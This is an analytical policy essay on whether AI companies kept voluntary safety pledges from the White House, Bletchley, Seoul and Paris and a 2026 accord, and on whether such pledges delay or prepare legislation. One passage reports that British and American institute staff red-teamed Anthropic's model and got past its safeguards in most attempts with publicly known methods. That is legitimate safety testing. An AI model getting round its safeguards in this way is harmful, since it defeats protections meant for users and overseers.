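Hosts have often lost power by the time companies' pledges can be checked. Sunak and Yoon both had by February 2025, when the safety frameworks promised at Seoul were due. The next host may also have other aims. According to CSIS, Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI at the Paris summit. TVC News wrote that the summit "went the other way" on risk thresholds, and Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

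Something similar could happen in 2027. Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester that November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. His officials will spend the year negotiating it, leaving them little time to follow up on the Paris Call, which Britain signed.

A government has less to lose from checking whether companies kept their pledges when a rival party secured those pledges. Keir Starmer's Labour government could have published a list of the companies that met the deadline set under Sunak. Its officials added the late signatories to the web page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, but the page does not record which companies complied.

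People also tend to remember the announcement of a pledge better than its text. In February 2025 an opinion article in Deccan Herald credited the Bletchley and Seoul meetings with "specific commitments" by large companies to test their systems with a network of safety institutes. Neither meeting's text contains that promise. A reader who believed the article would naturally assume the institutes were testing the companies' systems.

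### How researchers scored the White House commitments

The fullest check on any of these pledges is the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They scored all 16 companies that had joined the White House commitments.

The eight commitments are too vague to score as written, so the researchers turned short passages from the text into 30 yes-or-no items. Each commitment became two to seven items. The promise to research risks to society, for example, became four items on whether a company gives its trust and safety team real power, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

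A company got a point for each item that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers used blog posts, technical reports, product policies and similar material available by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish. For items about a particular model, they looked at the company's leading one.

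Two researchers separately scored every item for every company, and each had to supply a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs of judgements, or about 76%, and the whole group discussed the rest. That is a fairly high rate of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blamed much of it on the wording of the commitments. They had studied the text for months, so a journalist or a minister would have little chance of judging reliably whether a company had kept its commitments.

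### One commitment worked through

In the third commitment, companies promised to protect the weights of their unreleased models from theft. The researchers divided this commitment into three items and graded them strictly, as Anthropic's score shows.

To get the point, a company had to show that it keeps its model weights in a secure environment. General good practice in computer security did not count. Anthropic got the point because it had described measures specifically for protecting weights, including controls that require two people to approve an action.

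It also needed a programme to detect disloyal insiders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that such a programme existed, which was enough for a second point.

The remaining item was whether only staff who need the weights for their work have access to them. Anthropic's policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights, so Anthropic got no point for this item and scored two out of three, or 67%.

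Anthropic is unlikely to let any employee copy its most valuable files. Its score of zero almost certainly reflects a missing sentence in a document, and a company could have earned the point by adding that sentence and changing nothing else.

OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67%, while Amazon and Google scored 33%. Most of the others scored zero, including Meta and Stability AI. But those two let anyone download their leading models, so a zero for guarding the weights is not very informative in their case.

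### What the scores show

The average company met 16 of the 30 items, or 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple did worst with four items (13%), although it had joined only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

| Commitment | Items | Average score | Item that fewest companies met, with the number out of 16 |
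|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find dangers | 3 | 35% | Covering every danger listed in the text (2) |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% | Sharing it with government (2) |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | Detecting disloyal insiders (1 or 2) |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Setting up a bounty or contest (4) |
| Marking AI-generated sound and pictures | 4 | 92% | Marking sound (14) |
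| Publishing reports on models | 7 | 64% | Results of tests for severe dangers, and of adversarial testing (5 each) |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Giving trust and safety teams real power (2) |
| Using AI on society's greatest problems | 3 | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results, but the commitment ranks last either way. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which receives no points for this commitment in one part of the study and full marks in another.

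The high score for watermarks is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. If all eight such companies got all four points by default, leaving those points out would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%.

The figures on public reports are more informative, because this is the only commitment in which companies promised to publish something. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. Only five published the results of tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A company that ran such tests but didn't publish the results would still have fallen short of this commitment.

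Companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that joined in September averaged 45%. The researchers doubt that the extra seven weeks explain this, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suspect that the commitments suited the earlier companies' businesses better. Inflection AI's score supports this suspicion, because the company joined in July but scored 37%, below the September average. Without it, the July average rises to 74%.

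The other six July companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership helped their scores directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two items on sharing information. Those two items can explain less than seven of the 34 percentage points by which members led the other companies. The larger cause is probably that these companies build frontier models and employ people whose job is to write about the risks.

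### What the study could not see

The study's main limitation is that it counts undisclosed conduct as absent. Adobe, for example, attacks its own image generator to find flaws, but it got no point because it had not made clear which dangers it looked for. Companies may also have good reasons to stay silent, since a detailed account of how they guard their model weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but reply that at least one company disclosed something on every item about weights, so the others could probably say more without harm.

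Some scores may be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other practices worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Eight companies had published their own accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with those accounts. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting software flaws but didn't say whether they covered its AI. A minister who relied on the companies' accounts would have counted both promises as kept.

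The study is best read as a measure of what companies could prove from their own documents, so a score of 53% does not mean that they broke 47% of their promises.

### Early access for the British institute

After the Bletchley summit, the test of Sunak's "landmark agreement" was whether companies would give his new AI Safety Institute access to models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not done so, with Google DeepMind the partial exception. The Financial Times had reported in February that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a problem. These were reasonable questions, and a published agreement would have answered them. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

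Access to unreleased models improved soon afterwards. In June 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. In the autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them.

In the joint tests, institute staff examined whether the models could help with biology, hacking and software development. They also attacked the safeguards on Anthropic's model and got past them in most attempts, using publicly known methods. The institutes published the results about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and they had no power to delay the release.

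It is hard to give Bletchley all the credit for these tests, because Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. They were the only two companies to which Wang and colleagues gave a point for sharing information with government. Still, joint testing required a British institute, and Sunak's government had hired the people who did half of the testing. The tests are the best example so far of a summit promise that became regular practice.

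Companies could still decide for each model when to give testers access. Google confirmed in 2025 that it had given the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it on 25 March. Sunak had said that testing would come before release, but Google had not published a promise to do this.

### Which companies published a safety framework

The Seoul promise was easier to check because each company had to publish a document by a known date. METR's list of frameworks gives a rough count of how many of the 20 signatories published one. The list reached 12 companies in early 2025 and still had 12 at the end of that year.

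| When the framework appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Between the summit and January 2025 | Magic, Naver |
| Around the deadline of 10 February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |
| Not on METR's list | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

At least nine companies met the deadline, counting xAI, whose February 2025 document was marked as a draft and concerned future models. xAI said it would produce a revised version within three months, but missed that date and published one in August.

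The eight missing companies include all three Chinese signatories, so the group that met the first deadline was less geographically diverse than the full Seoul list. That diversity was the feature of the list that had most impressed observers. None of the eight had to explain its absence, though some may have internal documents and a few had probably stopped competing at the frontier. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit.

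Mistral later signed the European Union's code of practice, which also calls for a framework, and California's law has required one from the largest developers since January 2026. Whether companies keep this part of the Seoul promise therefore matters much less for OpenAI, Google and Meta, though it still matters for companies such as Zhipu and Samsung.

### The complaint about Google

Companies had also reaffirmed at Seoul that they would report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google explained the delay by calling the March version experimental, although the public could already use it.

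On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, organised the letter, and Time magazine reported it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

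A safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and a month is a long time when millions can use it at once. But the Seoul text doesn't say how soon a company must publish, so Google could read it as allowing a delay, and the parliamentarians could argue only that the delay defeated its purpose.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier. The White House commitments also covered only models above a certain level of capability, so any company could have made this argument from the beginning.

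The letter of complaint came from members of parliament and a campaign group, not the British government. The government had co-hosted the summit and had the most direct interest in whether Google kept its word, but it was also seeking investment from American technology companies.

### Promises that companies later changed

Anthropic kept its safety framework but dropped the most important commitment in it. The original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In the third version, published in February 2026, the company no longer promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

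Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. It argued that if it stopped development while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. In 2023 it had also hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, but this happened much less than it expected. Some of the strictest security measures in the old policy were probably more than any single company could achieve. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on risk.

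Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made much the same argument to Time. The argument is serious, and it applies to every pledge to hold back a model, because the company that keeps the pledge takes the whole loss while its rivals get the customers.

Critics thought the change defeated the purpose of the policy. A promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until it has a model it would rather not pause, and Anthropic was much closer to that position by early 2026 than in 2023. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that prompted a warning. He also thought the change showed that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

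Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with its promise at Seoul to hold back dangerous models. But the Seoul text allows changes that a company explains publicly, and Anthropic did explain this one. It may have followed the procedure while giving up the substance of its promise. The Seoul commitments don't provide for an inspector to decide whether that counts as a breach.

Other companies had already included similar exceptions in their policies. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework also linked some of its measures to what the rest of the field adopted. So Anthropic started from a stricter position than its competitors and moved towards theirs.

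Legally requiring companies to have a framework does not prevent this kind of change. California's law requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does make it harder for a company to weaken a promise unnoticed.

### Who checks the pledges of autumn 2026

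By early December 2026, no government had announced an official body to check any of the three texts that companies signed or helped to write that autumn.

Under Trump's accord, outside auditors and committees of the companies' own boards do the checking. Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen among developers, Duball reported, and Basu listed "police yourselves" among the terms of the White House meeting. The government can also review frontier models under a voluntary arrangement that the White House and leading developers reached in August, according to Nolan, but officials kept the rules private. If reviewers found that a company lacked the controls it promised in September, the public would have no obvious way to find out.

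The Paris Call is more strongly worded. In the version on Government.nl, the signatories commit to rigorous standards "under the oversight" of "competent national authorities", but they don't name the authorities or say which country's authority is responsible for which company. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have their headquarters in the United States, which did not sign, and it is unclear what a regulator in Bahrain or Sierra Leone could ask of them. The text also gives an existing international network a part in making test methods easier to compare. That role is useful but doesn't include inspection.

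The signatories also list the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork for the Call. They do not mention that eight of the 20 companies that made those commitments had no framework on METR's list, including Mistral, which also signed the Call.

Constantin reported that companies and governments are meant to judge their own choices against the Dumfries House Principles, so nobody else is likely to check whether they follow them.

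The EU's AI Office can check some of what companies promised in Paris, because the AI Act already requires companies to do it. But the Office would be enforcing the Act and would not need to mention the Call.

### How much the pledges changed

Companies did a fair amount of what they had promised, which is evidence that the pledges were not worthless. The average White House signatory could document 16 of 30 items, most of the Seoul signatories published a framework, and the British institute tested several important models before release.

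The usual explanation for what companies did after the announcements is that they would have done it anyway, which is often plausible for the White House commitments. Every company described its models' abilities, as it would have done in advertising, and OpenAI was already using outside experts to attack its models before it signed. But Wang and colleagues scored what companies could show at the end of 2024, and nobody has a matching record from before July 2023, so the scores can't separate practices companies already had from those they adopted later.

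The Seoul pledge could have caused at most eight of the 12 companies' frameworks. Three companies had published theirs before the summit, and Magic published in July 2024, about seven months before the British government added it to the list.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their safety frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, in the last eight days before the deadline. Four companies are very unlikely to have chosen the same week by chance, so the pledge almost certainly affected when they published. Its effect on what they would eventually have written is less clear, because European officials were drafting a code of practice that winter that was also going to ask for frameworks. A company that expected to need one by August may have finished it early for the Paris summit.

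Even that would be a benefit, since it gave outsiders a text to criticise six months sooner. It also roughly fits the stopgap explanation, in which a promise produces a document a little before a law would have required it. The explanation is weaker for Zhipu and the other companies that signed but published nothing. DeepSeek, which had never signed, also had no framework when the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, so signing seems to have made no difference between Zhipu and DeepSeek.

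The 2026 accord gives researchers a chance to do better. Londono saw it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, which people could use to measure what companies do. If the six companies published one list of the controls they had on 29 September 2026 and another on 29 March 2027, anyone could see what had changed in those six months. The accord's four points don't include publishing either list.

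## Whether pledges delay legislation or prepare it

Most research on whether voluntary pledges replace laws comes from environmental policy, because companies promised governments they would pollute less long before they promised to test AI models. Economists in that field treat a pledge as a bargain in which a company spends money to avoid a law that would cost it more. How much it will spend depends on how likely the law is.

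### What the threat of a law is worth

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled this bargain. A regulator offers a polluting company an agreement, and if the company refuses, the legislature may pass a law instead. Call the chance of that law *p*, its cost to the company *L* and the cost of the voluntary agreement *V*. Refusing costs the company *p* × *L* on average, so it accepts only if

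V ≤ p × L

If the law would cost the company 100, a 40% chance of legislation justifies a pledge costing up to 40, while a 10% chance justifies one costing no more than 10.

The official has a limit too, because he shouldn't accept a promise that does less good than holding out for the law. *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes based on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, includes an exercise that can be used to calculate both limits. Cutting pollution by *a* units is worth 100*a* − *a*²/2 to society. Each unit costs the company 20 under a law but 10 under an agreement, because an agreement lets the company choose its own method. The best law would require a cut of 80 units, where the benefit of one more unit equals its cost of 20.

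| Chance of a law | Smallest voluntary cut the official should accept | Largest voluntary cut the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 80 |
| 40% | 16 | 64 |
| 10% | 4 | 16 |

Both limits fall as the law becomes less likely. If the law has a 10% chance of passing, an official who cares only about the public should settle for about a twentieth of what the best law would require, since the alternative is probably nothing. A weak pledge is therefore poor evidence that the official was insincere, because he and the companies may both have known that no law was coming.

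The model also implies that a leader who rules out regulation weakens the pledge he is announcing. Suppose that companies think a law has a 40% chance and agree to a pledge that will cost them 30. While announcing it, the president says that he will not support any law, and the companies lower their estimate to 10%. The pledge now costs them three times the expected cost of the law. In the model, his statement would come too late to matter, because a company that agrees also complies. But an AI company can sign, spend nothing and see whether anybody notices, so the threat of a law has to last as long as officials want the company to comply.

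Biden said in July 2023, with the executives present, that managing AI would require new laws. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation when he announced the 2026 accord. The difference may have mattered less than it seems, because companies could see that Congress was unlikely to pass the laws Biden wanted.

The model assumes that companies dislike the law, which isn't always true. Technology executives were calling for AI regulation two weeks before the accord, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A company that already tests its models carefully could gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same. For such a company *L* is negative, and threatening it with a law achieves nothing. (Asking for a law that Congress probably won't pass is also cheap, so the executives' requests are weak evidence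 of what they want.)

### Companies that act first

A company can act before an official makes an offer. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, report that earlier research treats forestalling stricter rules as a leading reason for companies to clean up unilaterally. Segerson and Miceli's model leaves out this motive because it treats the chance of a law as fixed, whereas early action may make a law less likely.

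In the model in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), an official can raise the chance that a law passes by gathering evidence and answering objections about competitiveness, but he has to neglect other work to do so. He stops when a further increase in that chance is no longer worth the effort. If the company acts voluntarily, he stops sooner, because the law then has less left to achieve.

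Invented numbers can illustrate how large this effect could be. Let the law's benefit be 100, and let the effort the official needs to reach probability *p* be 100*p*², measured in the same units. He does best by choosing *p* so that 200*p* equals 100 minus the benefit companies already provide. If they provide nothing, he pushes until the law has a 50% chance. If they already provide 40, or two-fifths of the law's benefit, he stops at 30%, which is two-fifths lower.

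Fleckinger and Glachant find that early action by companies helps the public if the official's only tool is a law, since the public gets something even when the law fails to pass. If the official goes on to negotiate a voluntary agreement, early action does harm, because it weakens the threat of legislation and therefore the agreement. The result depends on how officials influence legislation. If they can make a law stricter but not more likely to pass, early action leaves the public neither better nor worse off.

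The 2026 accord looks a little like such a first move. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) summarises Semafor's reporting that Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated wording that became the accord. If so, the president announced a text that began with one of the companies it covers. This would be consistent with companies wanting to forestall a law, but somebody has to write the first draft, and Zuckerberg may have thought the controls sensible. Circulating a draft is also a smaller step than the early action in the model, where the company cuts its pollution before the official acts.

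In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a proposed pollution tax is less likely to pass the more the industry would lose from it, and companies that have already cleaned up don't have to pay it, so voluntary action can also make a law easier to pass by reducing opposition. Similarly, an AI company that already publishes a safety framework has less reason to fight a law requiring one. Pledges may therefore weaken both officials' desire to legislate and industry's opposition, and finding out which effect is larger requires looking at cases.

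Companies also join voluntary programmes when there is no regulatory threat. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, but it had withdrawn the proposal by June, after industry groups organised some 1,400 lobbies against it. That October the administration published a climate plan that consisted mostly of subsidies and voluntary programmes. An environmental campaigner complained that it had "no prospect of hammers or sticks", but companies still joined. Lyon and Maxwell report that one of them, Johnson & Johnson, received technical advice, free software, help with an action plan and a database of suppliers for taking part. None of the officials they interviewed at the Environmental Protection Agency thought that regulatory threats had been important.

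The signatories of the 2026 accord may also have signed for reasons unrelated to fear of Congress. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that on the day of the signing Trump repeated his support for the rapid expansion of data centres. Local opposition to data centres was growing, and the companies needed federal support. Nothing shows that Trump offered his backing in return for signatures. But a company that values a president's goodwill has reason to sign a pledge that demands little of it, even if there is no chance of a law.

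### Whether self-regulation reduces the demand for a law

The best experimental evidence comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The researchers tested how three groups that demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) respond when companies restrain themselves voluntarily. They reached the activists with the help of Audubon, a bird conservation society. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three less inclined to seek much stricter regulation.

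"Modest" means that a company doesn't have to offer anything close to what a law would demand. The result for officials is probably more important for AI than the result for voters. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about the events of 29 September 2026, so the accord can hardly have changed their minds about regulation. But there are only 535 members of Congress, and they follow such events as part of their job.

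Malhotra and his colleagues found the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined. By that standard, the AI pledges of autumn 2026 should have reduced people's support for a law only moderately. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign Trump's accord, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and no Chinese developer signed either one. A host who wants a law later might prefer an incomplete list, since the absence of some companies is the obvious argument for making the rules compulsory.

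Voluntary action could also increase support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, contrast this hypothesis with the idea that people stop asking for legislation once companies seem to be managing a problem. They had in mind practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, but voluntary action could increase support for AI legislation too. Someone who learns that OpenAI already hires outsiders to test its models may conclude that a law requiring this would do little damage, and may wonder why other companies should be exempt.

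Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on AI pledges. Most voters still wanted new regulations after the accord, so there is no sign of the quiescence Edelman described, though the polls could have missed a small decline in support. The environmental results may not fully apply to AI, because people have decades of experience with companies that promised to clean up rivers and some idea of whether the rivers got cleaner.

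### How the safety framework became a legal duty

The published safety framework is the clearest case of a pledge preceding a law. Within 20 months of the Seoul summit, a European code and a Californian statute had also called for companies to have one, and New York had passed its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

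| | Seoul pledge | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one by the Paris summit | Adopt one and give it to the AI Office | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Company sets them | Company defines measurable tiers of risk and justifies them | Company describes how it sets and assesses them | Much as in California |
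| Holding back a model | Yes, if risks stay above the company's thresholds | Yes, if the company finds the risks unacceptable | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Reporting a serious incident | Not mentioned | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | To the state, within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | To the state, within 72 hours |
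| Largest penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

At Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework. The most important change in California's act is that it requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. A company that ignores its own framework risks a lawsuit from the state's attorney general. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so describing a test that never took place could now be an offence.

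Pledges only partly prepared the way for legislation. Legislators could copy the framework because companies had already written frameworks of their own, but the duty to report an incident by a fixed date was new. Companies had not accepted it in the 2023 White House pledges or at Seoul, so legislators had to devise the deadlines themselves, and they chose different ones.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model fared much worse. The EU code keeps a version of it, although the company still judges whether the risk is acceptable. In the United States, legislators tried twice to impose such a duty. California's 2024 bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar prohibition, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated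 violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million.

American law adopted the Seoul pledge's easier commitment, to publish a safety framework, but not its harder promise to pause. A Californian company can still bind itself by writing that promise into its framework, but only until it publishes a new version. California's penalties are also small compared with the EU's, which can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, that would be about $10.5 billion, more than 10,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

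The idea of requiring companies to write down how they would handle severe risks was in circulation before the Seoul summit. Anthropic had published its framework eight months earlier. California's vetoed bill, which also required a written safety protocol, dates from February 2024, three months before the summit. European legislators had agreed on the main duties for powerful models in December 2023. Some legislators would surely have used the idea without any summit, so Seoul can't be given all the credit.

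The Seoul pledge may have made the duty easier to accept. By the time California's legislators debated SB 53 in the summer of 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had a framework, including most of the companies the act would cover. The legislators noted in the act that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and argued that their reporting was too inconsistent to rely on. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Lyon and Maxwell's model would predict this, since a company that already has a framework loses little when a law requires one. This is also the strongest evidence for the stopgap explanation, although the officials who prepared the law in Sacramento were not those who had secured the pledge in London and Seoul.

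### How much delay the pledges caused

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, more than three years after companies made their first pledges at the White House, but it doesn't follow that the pledges are to blame. Clinton's energy tax, for example, failed before the voluntary programmes began, but someone who saw only the programmes and the missing tax might conclude that the programmes had replaced it.

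The same was true in September 2026. On the 14th, two weeks before the accord, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee might advance that week, with OpenAI the most supportive. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation.

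The accord can't have caused a deadlock that existed before it. At most, it removed the remaining chance that Congress would pass a frontier safety law between 29 September and the end of the year. If that chance was 5%, the accord can't have reduced it by more than five percentage points. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation on the day of the signing. He hadn't promised any before then either.

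Trump prefers self-regulation, which leads him both to seek pledges and to oppose laws, so the two would appear together even if neither affected the other. Without the accord, he would probably still have opposed a law, but he would have had less to cite when reporters asked what he was doing about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and pressure on him might have grown. If the accord delays a law, it seems most likely to do so by reducing that pressure, mainly in 2027.

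In Britain, the evidence points to a different mechanism. Ministers promised a law in July 2024, eight months after the Bletchley summit, so the pledges didn't stop them from planning one. When Jonathan Reynolds rejected a British AI law in December 2026, his argument was about access to the newest models, not whether the companies' promises were good enough. Companies give Britain early access to those models voluntarily and could withdraw it. The government has built an institute around this access, so it has more to lose from annoying the companies than a government that never had it. If ministers worried about losing access, the success of the Bletchley arrangement helped to prevent the law.

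The prospect of pledges might also delay legislation before any company signs one. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad model regulators, companies and activists who can organise boycotts. They find that the mere possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. An official who thinks that companies may soon act on their own has a reason to wait, and this kind of delay is hard to document because a bill that was never drafted leaves no record.

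California and the European Union are the main evidence against a large delaying effect. Most of the companies that signed the White House and Seoul pledges have their headquarters or major offices in California, so its legislators knew about the pledges as well as anyone, and they still passed a law. European legislators finished the AI Act in the same months that companies were signing at Seoul. Pledges did not stop legislation where a majority wanted it, but they may matter more where a majority is in doubt, as in Congress.

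A pledge can also both delay a law and prepare it. Fleckinger and Glachant mention the European Commission's agreements with car manufacturers to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. In 1998 the European manufacturers promised that their new cars would emit an average of 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. In 2007, when they were clearly going to miss the target, the Commission proposed a binding limit, and legislators adopted one in 2009. The promise may have delayed the law by about ten years. But it had a number and a date, so the Commission could prove that the promise had failed, and the law regulated the same average that the industry had already agreed to measure. Trump's accord contains neither a number nor a date, so its failure would be much harder to prove.

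### The regulatory threat in December 2026

Public opinion favours regulation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test that would hold developers to account. Such polls raise the threat of regulation a little, because legislators can see from them that voting for it is politically safe. But most people chose candidates for other reasons, so the polls don't show that voting against it is risky.

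The midterm elections changed more, because Democrats won both chambers. Franzen wrote that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will choose which bills reach the floor. But Franzen saw no single Democratic mandate on AI, and Democrats still lack the Senate votes to pass a strict law without Republican votes. They held 47 seats before the election, so a gain of about seven leaves them short of the 60 votes that most bills need and far short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

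The companies' fear of a federal law therefore depends heavily on Trump. We can estimate how heavily with Segerson and Miceli's inequality by splitting the chance of a law into the chance that Congress passes a bill and the chance that the bill then survives a possible veto. The percentages and costs below are guesses.

| Situation | Congress passes a bill | The bill becomes law | Cost of the law to companies | Most that companies would spend on a pledge |
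|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican Congress, Trump opposed | 10% | 20% | 100 | 2 |
| Democratic Congress, Trump opposed | 40% | 20% | 100 | 8 |
| Democratic Congress, Trump willing to sign | 40% | 80% | 100 | 32 |
| Trump supports a law that copies the accord | 60% | 90% | 20 | 11 |

On these guesses, the election quadruples the threat but leaves it small. Trump could quadruple it again by saying he would sign a bill, whether or not he meant it, as long as the companies believed him. A president who wanted his accord to work would have good reason to say so. He hasn't, which is some evidence that he values the companies' goodwill, or the absence of rules, more than the strength of their promises.

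The last row concerns a proposal to turn the accord into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported after the signing that the administration was considering this, and Franzen noted that the accord's text leaves room for later legislation. A law would add a penalty and might add a regulator who reads the auditors' reports. But the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, so a law that merely repeated those would require little change from them. The proposal makes legislation more likely but also gives companies less reason to fear it, which could offset much of the added pressure on them.

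In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, a day after Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and in the week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's first element as "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Duties that OpenAI already has in California would then apply nationwide. Company promises that had become state law would become national law, and this last step would require almost nothing new of companies such as OpenAI.

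Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a Great American AI Act at about the same time. A bill with sponsors in both parties has a better chance of reaching 60 votes in the Senate than any bill Democrats could write alone. It would probably also have to be milder, which raises the problem in the last row of the table again.

A federal law could even reduce the overall threat of regulation. Congress has tried before to override state AI rules, and Duball reported a renewed push to do so. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weak national one, companies would no longer have to worry about what California or New York might require next. For now, the threat from those states doesn't depend on the president. New York's law takes effect within weeks, and either legislature could revive the ban on releasing dangerous models that its governor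 rejected.

The new majority in Congress can also pressure companies without passing a law, because its committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas from January. If a chair asked the six signatories for their first audit reports under the accord, the companies would have to produce the reports, fight the request or admit that they had none. This would require little from the government and would provide the outside check that the accord's text omits.
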